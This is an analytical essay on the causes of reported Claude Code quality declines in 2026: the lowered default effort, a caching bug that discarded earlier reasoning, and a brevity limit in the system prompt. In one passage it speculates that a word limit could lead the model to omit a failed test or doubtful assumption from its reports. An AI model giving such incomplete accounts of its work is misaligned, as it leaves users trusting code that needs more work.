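METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured a similar gap on the older SWE-bench. METR asked maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, whether they would accept AI-written code. Their acceptance rate was about 24 points below the automatic grader's pass rate, after METR adjusted both for how often human-written solutions succeed. A harness change that made the code clumsier but left it working would lower the maintainers' acceptance rate without lowering the automatic score.

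Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) reports that an audit by the company Datacurve found SWE-Bench Pro graded roughly a third of attempts wrongly. If those errors were random and equally common in both directions, they would shrink any real change to a third of its size, and a tester would need about nine times as many runs to detect it. Errors that recur on the same tasks would do less harm, and MarginLab's selection of tasks may have removed some of the worst ones.

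Security tests are relevant to a separate complaint, that Claude Code's output had become unsafe. Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, asks models to complete a function that they could write safely or unsafely, then scans the result. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers four kinds of weakness and includes Claude 4.5 and 4.6. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published later in the year, gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, unchanged in four years.

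These figures are a good reason to check code from any model, but they don't show a decline in spring. Veracode compares different models, while the complaint was that one product got worse over time. Completing a single function also involves no long session and little of the harness. The later report used 80 tasks, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 11 points. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 62% and GPT-5.5 at 68%, a gap of about five tasks.

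Veracode found that reasoning made more difference to code security than model size did, according to eSecurity Planet. It is therefore plausible that lower effort produced less secure code, and a tester could check by giving Claude Code the same functions at both effort settings.

### Had users simply grown used to it?

Since benchmarks had confirmed so little, some people suspected that users were imagining the decline. On this view, a new model impresses people at first, and then they give it harder work and notice its mistakes. Willison (2025) observed that complaints about degraded models often turn out to be unfounded, although he was writing about a real case, in which a faulty server update had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

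The best evidence for this theory comes from a developer in the January discussion who runs a consumer product built on a language model. The developer wrote that heavy users always say the model is getting worse, even when every available measure shows otherwise. Several times the developer announced an improvement that had not gone live, and users immediately wrote in to praise the restored performance. This is close to a placebo test, though the developer gave no numbers.

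The January discussion as a whole also supports it. People were already calling Claude lazy or "way dumber than before" five weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. Their accounts also conflicted. Over the same holiday period, everything worked well for one user, while another got such bad results that they switched to rival tools. If some users are always complaining, a wave of complaints is hard to interpret, and publicity makes it harder. VentureBeat reports that posts on X spread Laurenzo's analysis and the BridgeBench result in April, so people who had a bad session that week had a ready explanation for it.

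Habituation can't explain everything, because Anthropic confirmed three changes that made the product worse. It also doesn't directly explain Vanik's logs, since a user's disappointment doesn't change how many files the model opened before an edit.

An indirect version is harder to rule out. The same developer suggested that people give a model careful hints until they trust it, then stop without noticing. Their projects also grow, so a request that looks the same to them is a harder task for the model. Both effects could change the model's behaviour in the logs without any change at Anthropic. Vanik scaled up his work because the early results had been so good, so this may have happened to him. Comparing the instructions in his saved prompts from February and March could help to settle whether it did.

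Some users changed their minds in the other direction. In the April discussion, one developer said they had believed in the honeymoon effect until the previous two or three weeks, when they began seeing new problems. Others noticed no decline, and several of them said they planned in detail and split their work into small, separate tasks. Their experience is consistent with a fault that mainly harms long sessions, but small tasks are also easier for any model, so it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

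## The decision to lower the default effort

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium. In the postmortem seven weeks later, Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

A model usually answers better if it writes more reasoning first, but every extra token takes time and money. A test-time compute curve plots the quality of a model's answers against the computation it uses while answering. The curve typically rises quickly and then levels off. SitePoint, a site for web developers, reported an example from a later model, Opus 5. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Opus 5 at medium effort was nearly as accurate as the best configurations tested and used about 1.5 times the baseline computation, compared with about three times at high effort.

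Past some point, more thinking can do harm. Anthropic's *Model configuration* documentation warns that the max effort level is "prone to overthinking". A commenter replying to bcherny on Hacker News suggested that this is because mistakes accumulate. If the model has a small chance P of picking a wrong token at each step, its chance of writing N tokens without a mistake is (1 − P)^N. With P at 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000. Another commenter answered that models can recover from a bad token, which must be true, because otherwise long reasoning would almost never help.

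Anthropic decides how much work an effort level such as medium stands for on each model. On Opus 4.6, according to Cherny, medium effort was the number 85. Anthropic also decides which level Claude Code uses when the user hasn't picked one. Claude Code sends that level to the API with every request, as the effort parameter.

### Why Anthropic chose medium

Soon after Opus 4.6 came out in February, users told Anthropic that the model sometimes thought so long at high effort that the interface seemed frozen. Those users also waited longer and used far more tokens than others. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks". Medium effort also avoided the occasional very long waits and made subscribers' usage limits last longer. Cherny called it a sweet spot for most users.

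Anthropic published no figures for the loss or the gain, and a slight average loss can be a large one for some people. Suppose the model solves 90 of every 100 tasks at either level, but its success rate on the ten hard ones falls from 60% at high effort to 40% at medium. The overall rate drops only from 96% to 94%, but a developer who does only hard tasks loses a third of their successes. One commenter on Hacker News guessed that most people use Claude Code to fix the visible parts of websites and would rather have fast, cheap answers than strong performance on very difficult problems. If so, medium may have suited most users while failing the people who complained most.

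The very long waits were occasional, but the new default reduced the work on every request from anyone who kept it. The frozen-looking screen was also partly a display problem, and Anthropic later changed the display. On April 14, according to the release notes, Anthropic made Claude Code show hints about its thinking sooner, and the next day it added a rotating progress hint. By then Anthropic had already begun to undo the lower default.

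Some of the complaints match the effects of lower effort on an agent. Hallie explains that at lower effort Claude tends to ask the user for more context instead of spending tokens to find something out. She advises people to raise the level if the model skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up partway through reorganising existing code. Developers reported all of these problems in March. This makes the lower default a likely cause for users who had never changed the setting, but it isn't proof, since Laurenzo's group had similar trouble while reportedly running at max effort.

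### How users could have found out

Cherny dated the change to March 3, but the postmortem and the release notes both date it to March 4. March 4 is the better date because the release notes were written at the time, though the rollout may have begun the evening before. The difference doesn't affect any of the evidence.

Anthropic announced the change as the first of three items in the release notes for version 2.1.68. Claude Code also showed a dialog that explained the reasons and let people opt out, and it displayed the effort level the first few times they opened the program. In a March 6 post on X quoted by Axios, Cherny told users that they could change the level at any time and that Claude Code would remember their choice.

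Many users missed the note anyway, and its wording probably contributed. According to the copy in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 "now defaults to medium effort" and called this "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". Anthropic didn't mention that the default had been high or that its tests had found some loss of quality, so a reader could easily take the change for a small improvement.

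The note also named only subscribers to Max and Team, the plan for smaller organisations, so an Enterprise customer who read every note that March would have concluded that the change didn't apply to them. The later notes imply that Pro, Enterprise, API-key and cloud users were also on medium effort, but they don't give the date those groups moved. They also contain no announcement of a medium default for Sonnet 4.6, which the postmortem lists among the affected models.

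The dialog had a different weakness, which was that people could easily dismiss and forget it. It appeared when they opened Claude Code to work, and they would have had little reason to think of it a week later when an edit went wrong. The user who lost a day's work before learning of the new default now sets effort to max and has reported no terrible sessions since.

In the postmortem, Anthropic says it tried to make the setting clearer after complaints began, with notices at startup, a selector for the effort level, and the return of "ultrathink", a keyword that raises the effort for a single turn. According to the release notes, however, "ultrathink" came back in version 2.1.68, the same release that lowered the default, so its return wasn't a response to complaints about the change. Cherny also described the startup display as part of the original rollout.

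Anthropic also made the effort level more visible in some ways and less visible in others. On March 5 it began showing the level beside the logo and the progress spinner. On March 10, six days after the default changed, it replaced another reminder in the terminal, a persistent icon, with a brief notification. The same release added a permanent indicator for people who run Claude Code inside the editor VS Code. It also removed max from the available levels, though max was back by early April.

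### What it means that most users kept medium

Anthropic reports that most users stayed on medium despite these efforts, though it gives no percentage. It reversed the decision anyway because users said they would rather start with higher intelligence and lower the effort for simple tasks. This feedback seemed to conflict with the usage data, which suggested that most people were content with medium.

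The usage data is weak evidence that users preferred medium effort, because people keep defaults for many reasons. Some users hadn't noticed the setting, and some trusted Anthropic's statement that medium works well for most tasks. Others may have wanted their usage limits to last longer, or tried both levels and seen no difference. Only the last two groups expressed a preference for medium, and a count of who kept the default can't separate them from the rest.

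Anthropic could test which default users prefer by randomly starting half of its new users on high and half on medium, then counting how many in each group change the setting. Suppose 15% of the medium group move up and 10% of the high group move down. Most users would have kept their default, whichever level it was. The result would suggest that about 15% of all users would leave medium and about 10% would leave high, while the other 75% would stay on whichever level they were given. Among the users who care enough to change the setting, high would be preferred by three to two.

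Anthropic could already have made a rough version of this comparison. High effort was the default for four weeks in February and medium for the weeks after, so it could have compared how many users switched away from each default. It could also have counted how many opted out in the dialog, which at least showed them the choice. It has published none of these numbers.

People can also keep a setting they chose themselves out of habit. In *Using Opus 5 'Low' is better than expected*, a developer describes keeping Opus 5 at max effort "without thinking twice", then trying low for a few days. The developer could hardly tell the results apart on website design, and now starts at low and raises the level for harder tasks. The developer had chosen max but didn't need it for most of their work, so even an active choice is uncertain evidence of what someone needs.

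Anthropic's current advice makes the data even harder to interpret. Hallie tells users to keep the default for most tasks, and says it reflects what most people would want to spend. Anthropic's training material calls it "the recommended balance for everyday work". Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* says the recommended level in the Claude apps is the one marked "Default". People who follow this advice will keep the default whatever it is, so it would be circular for Anthropic to treat their behaviour as a sign of what they want.

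There is still a good argument for the higher default, regardless of what most users prefer. Users notice the wait when the model thinks too much, and they can turn the level down. When it thinks too little, they see a plausible edit and may not find the mistake for days, and even then they can't know that a higher level would have avoided it. The argument is weakened somewhat because high effort also uses up usage limits faster, and subscribers may not connect that with the setting either.

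### Who got high effort back on April 7

According to the postmortem Anthropic published on April 23, all users "now default" to xhigh effort on Opus 4.7 and high effort on every other model. This had been true for only a day, because the April 7 release left out Pro and Max subscribers, who did not get the change until April 22.

Two other documents make it unlikely that these subscribers got high effort before the notes recorded it. On April 6, Cherny wrote that the company would test high effort as the default for Teams and Enterprise, and he announced no such plan for individual subscribers. The next day's release closely matches this plan. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026), a summary of that week's releases, also lists the change for Pro and Max as new.

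| Users of Opus 4.6 | Moved to medium | Back on high | Days on medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Max | March 4 | April 22 | 49 |
| Enterprise, API key, cloud | no date in the notes | April 7 | – |
| Pro | no date in the notes | April 22 | – |

A Max subscriber who kept the default on Opus 4.6 was exposed to both the lower default and the caching error for 15 days, not the 12 implied by the postmortem's dates, and was still on medium effort the following week. This makes complaints from individual subscribers in mid-April easier to explain than they would be from the postmortem alone. Because these subscribers pay a flat fee, the order in which Anthropic reversed the change also added to suspicion that it was trying to save computing capacity, which the company denied to Axios.

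### Effort defaults since then

With Opus 4.7, Anthropic raised the default past high to xhigh. Its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* calls xhigh the best setting for most coding tasks and explains that existing users who had never set a level would move to it automatically. A Max subscriber who never set a level and switched to each new Opus model on its launch day thus went from high to medium to xhigh in ten weeks.

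The current defaults in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, are these:

| Model | Default effort |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | high |
| Opus 4.7 | xhigh |
| Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | high |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | medium |

Opus 5.5 is the default model on every subscription plan, so a new subscriber today starts on medium, the level that Anthropic dropped as the default in April. But medium doesn't mean the same amount of work on every model, because Anthropic calibrates the effort levels separately for each one. At the same level, Opus 5.5 usually thinks more per turn than Opus 5, and in Anthropic's tests on coding and office work, it did at least as well on medium as Opus 5 did on high. Similarly, Hallie reports that Opus 4.8 at its default of high gave better results than Opus 4.7 at its default of xhigh, for about the same number of tokens.

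These comparisons answer the complaint that a new release is worse than the one before. They don't measure how much quality a user loses by running Opus 5.5 at medium effort instead of high, the tradeoff that went wrong in March. Anthropic did avoid one of its earlier mistakes by making medium the default when the model launched, so nobody sees a model they already rely on get worse overnight. Cherny had written in April that the company should ideally have done the same with Opus 4.6.

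Claude Code now saves the effort level separately for each model, and the single level that older versions stored in a user's personal settings does not apply to Opus 5.5. A developer who switched to high after the trouble in March starts on medium again with Opus 5.5 if that choice is stored only in the older form. Anthropic recommends starting at medium instead of carrying over the level used on Opus 5. Claude Code shows the current level in the session header and, briefly at startup, at the bottom of the screen.

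## The caching error that discarded earlier reasoning

On March 26 Anthropic changed Claude Code to leave old reasoning out of the first request when someone returns to a session after more than an hour. That request is a full cache miss, and Anthropic wanted to make it smaller. Because of a coding error, Claude Code kept discarding reasoning, including new reasoning, for as long as the program stayed open.

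Cherny explained the purpose of the change on Hacker News after 6keZbCECT2uB, a user who often leaves sessions idle for days, wrote that it made no sense. He said cache misses after long breaks were using up a great many of users' tokens. In his extreme example, a session of 900,000 tokens, sending one more message after a break writes all of them to the cache at once. This uses a significant share of the usage limit, especially on the Pro plan.

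The team had first tried advising people on X and showing a tip in Claude Code to run /clear, which starts an empty conversation. *The 5-Hour Quota, Boris's Tweet, and What the Source Code Actually Reveals* (Barazany, 2026), which draws on a leaked copy of the program, reports that the tip appeared after 75 idle minutes in conversations of at least 100,000 tokens. The team then tried removing old tool results, messages or thinking from the request. Cherny reported that removing thinking "performed the best", but gave no figures.

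SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington analysis of coding-agent sessions, estimates that keeping the cache from expiring whenever the user pauses would cut the cost of Claude sessions by up to 20%, at July 2026 prices. The estimate covers all pauses that led to a cache miss, so the savings for breaks of more than an hour alone must be smaller.

Even without the error, Anthropic's remedy would have removed reasoning that some users wanted to keep. One commenter proposed that Claude Code show how much of the usage limit it would take to resume a session in full, and how much dropping old thinking would save, then let the user choose. Another replied that people who use an expensive tool should learn how its caching works. That is a lot to expect of users when Claude Code drops the reasoning without notifying them.

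### What the setting removes

Claude Code used an API setting called `clear_thinking_20251015`. It removes thinking blocks on Anthropic's servers before the conversation reaches the model, while Claude Code's own copy of the conversation stays complete. Its `keep` value sets how many of the latest turns retain their thinking.

A turn here is everything the model does in response to one user message, so it can include many tool calls and thinking blocks. Anthropic's *Context editing* says that a message containing only tool results continues the current turn, and any other user message starts a new one. The current turn counts towards the number of turns to keep.

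Claude Code sent the setting with keep:1. When the user has just sent a message, the turn in progress is still empty, so keep:1 clears all earlier reasoning. Anthropic wanted this to happen on the first request after the break and the history to include reasoning again after that. Instead, Claude Code attached keep:1 to every later request. The value counts back from the end of the conversation, so the cutoff moved forward with each new user message.

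In the invented session below, a developer is fixing wrong dates on invoices. The letters stand for the model's thinking blocks, in the order it writes them.

| Time | What the request adds | Reasoning the model receives: intended design | Faulty design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | First task | none | none |
| 10:01 | Result of a tool call | A | A |
| 10:15 | Second task | A, B | A, B |
| 11:45 | Third task, after the break | none | none |
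| 11:46 | Result of a tool call | D | D |
| 12:00 | Fourth task | D, E | none |
| 12:01 | Result of a tool call | D, E, F | F |
| 12:02 | Another result, plus a message the developer typed while the tool ran | D, E, F, G | none |
| 12:03 | Result of a tool call | D, E, F, G, H | H |

The request at 12:02 is the worst case. The model is partway through the fourth task and has written F and G to plan it. The developer adds a remark such as "keep the old format for exports", which starts a new turn, and the model loses the plan while still carrying it out.

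In the postmortem, Anthropic describes the setting as keeping only the most recent "block" of reasoning, but it may have counted turns instead. If it kept only one block, the model would have lost part of its plan after almost every tool call. Anthropic treats the loss of the current turn's reasoning as specific to messages sent during a tool use.

### A switch that stayed on deliberately

Anthropic writes that after clearing once, Claude Code would "resume sending full reasoning history", but the intended design in the table includes only reasoning written since the break. If it had also restored A, B and C, the text would have changed from A onward and the next request would have missed the cache again. Two misses in a row would have cost more than never clearing any reasoning.

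The programmer who wrote the feature seems to have seen this problem. In a comment in *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the source, a programmer describes the clearing as a switch that stays on once an idle hour has triggered it. The stated reason is that going back to the full history would spoil the newly built cache. Khare, a developer who spent a day reading Claude Code's source, describes that source as a leaked snapshot.

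This is hard to reconcile with the postmortem, which describes the repeated clearing as simply a bug. The programmer probably repeated the clearing on purpose, to keep the old reasoning out, and overlooked that keep:1 would remove new reasoning too. Clearing only the reasoning from before the break would have protected the cache, but a cutoff that moved with every message damaged it. The copy can't settle this, because it may differ from the version Anthropic shipped.

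### From lost reasoning to the symptoms

After the error began, the model still received the user's messages, its own replies, and all its tool calls with their results, but it often lacked the reasoning behind its earlier actions.

Suppose the model worked out in block D that exports use a different date format, so it deliberately left one function unchanged. At 12:00 it sees an unexplained inconsistency and may "correct" it. If it ruled out a file in block F, it may open that file again at 12:02. A developer would see forgetfulness or repetition and some odd tool calls, which are the symptoms Anthropic attributes to the error.

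The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic published no test of the same tasks with and without earlier reasoning. The loss may also not have been severe. Developers did useful work with Opus models up to 4.1 and Sonnet models up to 4.5, for which Anthropic says the API kept only the last turn's thinking by default. But Opus 4.6 keeps all its thinking by default, and it may depend on that thinking more if Anthropic trained it that way.

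The harm also depended on how people worked. After a long break, someone who steered the agent with frequent short messages would have lost reasoning each time. The model kept its reasoning throughout a turn, so someone who gave it one long instruction and left it alone would have lost little. The setting stayed on only until the program closed, so restarting Claude Code would have ended the problem until the next long break. Willison was vulnerable because he had left all 11 of his old sessions running.

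Some sessions lost context for other reasons. *Claude Code 更新 v2.1.101* (qpzm7903, 2026), a copy of the release notes, lists two other faults that Anthropic fixed in the same version. In one, Claude Code could lose the context of a large session when the user resumed it. In the other, it could connect a resumed session to an unrelated subagent's conversation. A developer who returned to a session after a break had no easy way to tell which fault had affected it.

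### What the extra cache misses cost

At Anthropic's published prices for Opus 4.6, reading a million tokens from the cache costs $0.50. Writing them costs $10 for the one-hour cache or $6.25 for the five-minute one. Cherny's 900,000 tokens would cost $0.45 as a cache hit and $9.00 as a miss with the one-hour cache. If a tenth of them were old thinking, clearing it would reduce the cost of the miss to $8.10.

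Subscribers pay a flat fee, but the prices give a rough idea of how quickly a cache miss might use up their limits. Clearing the thinking saves only a modest amount in this example because thinking is a small part of the conversation. The servers would still have to process the files and command output again.

The error caused further cache misses on later turns. According to Anthropic, when a thinking block disappears, only the text before it stays in the cache. In the invented session, the message at 12:00 removes D and E, so the cache remains valid only up to the user's message at 11:45.

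To put a price on this, suppose a conversation has reached 190,000 tokens. The last turn accounts for 20,000 of them, including 3,000 tokens of thinking near its start. The user now sends a short message:

| Case | Read from cache | Written again | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended design | 190,000 | 0 | $0.10 |
| Error, earlier text still found in the cache | 170,000 | 17,000 | $0.26 |
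| Error, no earlier text found | 0 | 187,000 | $1.87 |

The case in the last row can occur because the servers search the cache backwards from the end of the request and check only 20 positions for a stored match. An unbroken run of tool calls counts as one position, and so does an unbroken run of results, so about nine calls, each followed by its result, fill the window. After a turn of that length, the last usable entry would be out of reach. Claude Code could avoid this by marking a second starting point for the search, but Anthropic's account doesn't cover that detail.

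If the new turn takes ten requests and adds 2,000 tokens between requests, its input costs about $1.17 when caching works as intended. With the error, it costs $1.31 in the milder case and $2.93 in the worse one. The extra drain on a subscriber's limit could have been barely noticeable or very large, depending on details Anthropic hasn't published.

Anthropic wrote only that it believes these cache misses drove the complaints about limits. It could have checked, because for each response the API reports how many tokens were read from the cache and how many were written to it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* advises users to watch the same two numbers and explains that if writes stay high turn after turn, something in the earlier text keeps changing.

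The dates suggest that the error was at most one cause of the complaints about the five-hour limit. Barazany wrote on April 1 that many of these complaints had reached Cherny about ten days earlier, before the change shipped. VibeCodeHQ reports that on April 13, three days after the fix, Cherny gave two other explanations: cache misses in sessions with very long histories, and plugins that ran background agents. Some users instead blamed a shorter cache lifetime, which is a separate dispute.

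In February, Willison (2026) quoted a member of the Claude Code team as saying that the team runs alerts on the cache hit rate and declares an incident when it falls too low. Barazany found a 728-line diagnostic in the leaked source that logs any drop in cached reads that exceeds both 5% and 2,000 tokens. Even the milder case in the table would trigger it. If the misses had been large and widespread, the overall hit rate should have fallen enough to set off an alert, and the postmortem mentions none. The affected sessions were more likely a small part of all traffic, though some of their users may still have lost a lot of their limit.

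### Why reviews, tests and staff use missed it

The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It was in place for 15 days, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The error was hard to catch partly because it appeared only in stale sessions. A tester can move a program's clock forward instead of waiting an hour, but the test must also include a second message after the break. In the invented session, the two designs behave identically at 11:45 and 11:46 and first differ at 12:00, when the user sends that second message. A test that stopped once the model had finished its first task would have passed. The error also caused no crashes, so the only visible sign was that the model made somewhat worse decisions.

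Two unrelated experiments also hid the error. One involved message queuing on Anthropic's servers and ran only inside the company. Anthropic doesn't explain how it hid the error. It may have changed what happened to messages that staff typed while a tool was running, which would have concealed the worst case, but that is a guess.

The other was a change in how Claude Code displays thinking. Anthropic says the change "suppressed this bug in most CLI sessions", meaning sessions in the terminal, so staff didn't find the error even when they tested the public version. The leaked code in *source dump of claude code* suggests how this happened. Claude Code sends the clearing instruction only when the thinking text is not hidden. When the text is hidden, Opus 4.6 gets no instruction and keeps all its reasoning by default.

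If the display change worked this way for the public too, most people who used Claude Code in a terminal never encountered the error. It would have affected the minority who could still see thinking summaries, and perhaps people using the other products. Anthropic hasn't published the number of affected sessions, and the postmortem's summary makes the problem sound broader.

The error probably didn't contribute to the decline Vanik recorded, even in the final week, because all the thinking text in his logs was hidden from March 12, two weeks before the error shipped. If the leaked code matches what users were running, anyone who followed Cherny's April 6 advice and restored the summaries became vulnerable to the error until April 10.

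The programmer wrote in a comment in that part of the code that the instruction is skipped because hidden blocks contain nothing the model can see. The comment is probably mistaken or loosely worded, since Claude Code sends back an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which would have little purpose if the model couldn't use it. If the comment were true, hiding the text would itself have taken earlier reasoning away from the model, and Cherny would have been wrong to call it a display change.

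### The test with a newer model

During the investigation, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer, Code Review, on the pull requests (proposed code changes) that had introduced the error. Opus 4.7 found the error when given all the repositories needed to understand the change, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The result makes sense given how the error worked. A reviewer who saw only Claude Code's source would find a switch that stays on and, if the leaked copy is accurate, a comment explaining why it should. To see the mistake, the reviewer would also need to know that the API counts turns from the end of the conversation. Anthropic says the error was at the intersection of Claude Code's handling of history, the API and the model's thinking, so the information needed to find it was probably spread across several repositories. The test shows that a model could find the problem by reading the code, without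 running a stale session.

The result is much weaker evidence about which model reviews code better. Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran each model, and the same model can find an error on one run and miss it on the next. If each model had a 50% chance of finding this error, running each once would produce Anthropic's result a quarter of the time.

Anthropic also ran the test with hindsight, already knowing which pull requests to examine and which repositories mattered. A reviewer in March would have faced this change among many harmless ones. A model that flags every change would catch this error too, but programmers would soon learn to ignore it. A fair comparison would give both models a large set of past changes, some with known errors and some without, and count false alarms as well as errors found.

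## The instruction to write less and the tests it passed

On April 16, the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added two length limits to Claude Code's system prompt. The model was to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Its final replies were to be at most 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

Anthropic wanted the limit because Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more output tokens. In the weeks before the launch, the company worked on the problem through training, the system prompt and the way Claude Code displays thinking. It used all three, and later traced the harm to the limit it had added to the prompt. The limit also applied to people who stayed on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic had written it for Opus 4.7.

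### A limit that staff already had

On March 31, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source by including a debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The leaked code, as copied in CodeDocs Vault's *Prompts and Guardrails (verbatim)*, contains the same two limits in almost the same words, but only in the version for Anthropic's own staff. According to a programmer's comment in the code, the limits produced about 1.2% fewer output tokens than a general instruction to be concise, and were for staff only "to measure quality impact first".

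Staff therefore had the limit at least 16 days before the public did, which fits Anthropic's statement that it tested the change for several weeks. At $25 per million output tokens, the price of Opus 4.6, a task with 20,000 output tokens costs 50 cents, and the saving given in the comment would reduce that by about half a cent. Anthropic may have expected a larger saving on Opus 4.7, but it hasn't published a figure.

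The public version already contained instructions to be brief, but no numeric limits. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) quotes an instruction to go straight to the point and "be extra concise". An older prompt had limited answers to fewer than four lines, but Anthropic softened that limit in version 2.0, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025).

### How a limit on visible text could harm code

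The limit didn't cover thinking blocks or the contents of tool calls, so a model that followed it literally could reason as long as before and write the same edits. Anthropic hasn't explained why the model's coding got worse. Several explanations are plausible, but nobody has published a test of them in Claude Code.

One is that the model does some of its reasoning in visible text, which shapes what it writes next just as thinking does. On steps without a thinking block, the model can only work something out before its next tool call by writing it in commentary. Suppose a test failure has two possible causes. Describing both, and a check that would tell them apart, might take 60 words. With a limit of 25 words, the model may name the more likely cause and start editing.

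Commentary also stays in the history, where the model can reread its plans. This probably mattered less, because Claude Code normally sent back the earlier thinking too once the caching error was fixed.

The model may instead have applied the instruction too broadly, by thinking less, reading fewer files or skipping checks. Anthropic could test this by comparing how many thinking tokens and tool calls the model uses with and without the instruction.

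The 100-word limit on final replies could also lead Claude to leave out a failed test or a doubtful assumption, and the user might then accept code that needs more work. If an evaluation graded written answers, the limit could lower the score without changing any code.

Anthropic said that writing more makes Opus 4.7 smarter, which suggests that the limit cut off useful extra text. If so, Opus 4.6, which writes less, should have lost less, but Anthropic reported the same drop for both models. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the measurements may be too imprecise to show a difference.

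Research on brevity instructions is also inconclusive. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 questions and found 115 on which small models beat large ones. Seven models then answered those 115 questions again, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim concludes that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much.

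The gain is probably exaggerated. Hakim picked questions on which the large models had done badly, so almost any change of prompt would probably raise their scores. The experiment also left out the other 1,370 questions, where an average loss of 2.2 points would cancel the gain.

On reading comprehension, the large models fell slightly further behind the small ones when told to be brief. Hakim suggests that elaboration is useful there because the questions require a model to combine several sentences. Prompts that allowed only the bare answer lowered accuracy for both large and small models. A coding agent may need its commentary for the same reason, since it also has to combine information, often from many files. But the study tested older open models on single questions without tools, so the comparison with Claude Code is loose.

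### What the 3% figure leaves out

Anthropic's tests before the launch had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, it ran more ablations, which measure the effect of a line in the prompt by comparing scores on the same tasks with and without it. This time it tested on a wider range of tasks, and in one evaluation Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower with the length limit in the prompt. Anthropic gave no result for Sonnet 4.6.

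Anthropic didn't name the evaluation, give the number of tasks or the margin of error, or say whether the 3% drop was relative or in percentage points. Starting from a score of 56%, a relative drop of 3% is only 1.7 points. Detecting it would take about three times as many runs as the thousands needed to detect a three-point drop.

The results of the other evaluations matter too, because someone who makes enough comparisons will find some drops by chance. Suppose Anthropic tested 20 lines on ten evaluations, or 200 comparisons for each model. If none of the lines had any effect, and each comparison had a 2.5% chance of a false drop, about five comparisons per model would show one. The same false drop would appear on both models in only about one such investigation in eight, so the agreement between the two models is the best reason to believe the result.

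Even if the harm is real, 3% may overstate it, because a result that stands out among many evaluations often does so partly by luck. If the other evaluations showed no loss, the average harm across all of them was also much smaller than 3%, though users whose work resembled that one evaluation could still have lost more than the average user.

Anthropic was probably right to remove the limit without waiting for better evidence. If the drop wasn't real, removing the limit would use some extra tokens, whereas keeping a harmful instruction would make the product worse for every user.

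### Prompt lines that do harm together

In the summary of its postmortem, Anthropic wrote that the limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". It didn't name the other changes. The invented pass rates below show how two changes can each be harmless alone and still do damage together:

| | Without the length limit | With the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without the other changes | 70% | 70% |
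| With the other changes | 70% | 67% |

The score falls only when the prompt includes both the limit and the other changes. A tester who adds either one alone to the old prompt sees no loss. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it as the difference between the limit's effect in the two rows: (67 − 70) − (70 − 70) = −3 points.

Ablation would find the problem here, because it starts from the finished prompt in the bottom right cell. Deleting either the limit or the other changes brings the score back to 70%, so Anthropic couldn't tell from the test which to remove.

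Ablation fails when either change alone causes the full drop. In that case, only the top left cell is 70% and the other three are 67%. Removing one change at a time leaves the score at 67%, so both changes look harmless even though together they lower the score from 70% to 67%.

Testing every pair of lines would take many runs, because forty lines form 780 pairs and measuring an interaction as precisely as the effect of a single line takes about four times as many runs. Comparing the whole new prompt with the whole old one would take far fewer. That would show the loss in both examples, but not which line to delete.

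Testing a line on staff has a related weakness, because the rest of the prompt was different for Anthropic's staff. According to *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, a chapter on the leaked code, only the staff version told the model to verify its work before reporting a task complete. CodeDocs Vault adds that the staff version put the reader's understanding ahead of terseness, while the public one asked for extra concision. A 25-word limit that was harmless with the staff instructions might therefore do some harm with the public ones. This is a guess, since the public prompt may have changed before April 16 and Anthropic hasn't said which prompt its evaluations used.

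According to comments in the code, some other staff-only instructions need an A/B test on outside users before a general release. Such a test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups, would have tried the length limit together with the rest of the public prompt. The postmortem doesn't mention an A/B test of the length limit.

Anthropic later found other instructions that clashed. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's Claude Code team describes single requests in which the system prompt, the user's message and skills (reusable sets of instructions) gave conflicting guidance on documentation and comments. He writes that Claude can generally work out what the user wants but has to think more carefully to do so. He doesn't say how much such conflicts reduce accuracy.

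Shihipar also reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Most of the removed text may be unnecessary for newer models. But the length limit had also passed Anthropic's first set of evaluations, so the strength of this evidence depends on how small a loss the tests can detect.

### The brevity instructions that remained

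InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user found the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic announced the removal. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps but not Claude Code's. Outsiders therefore have to extract it from the program.

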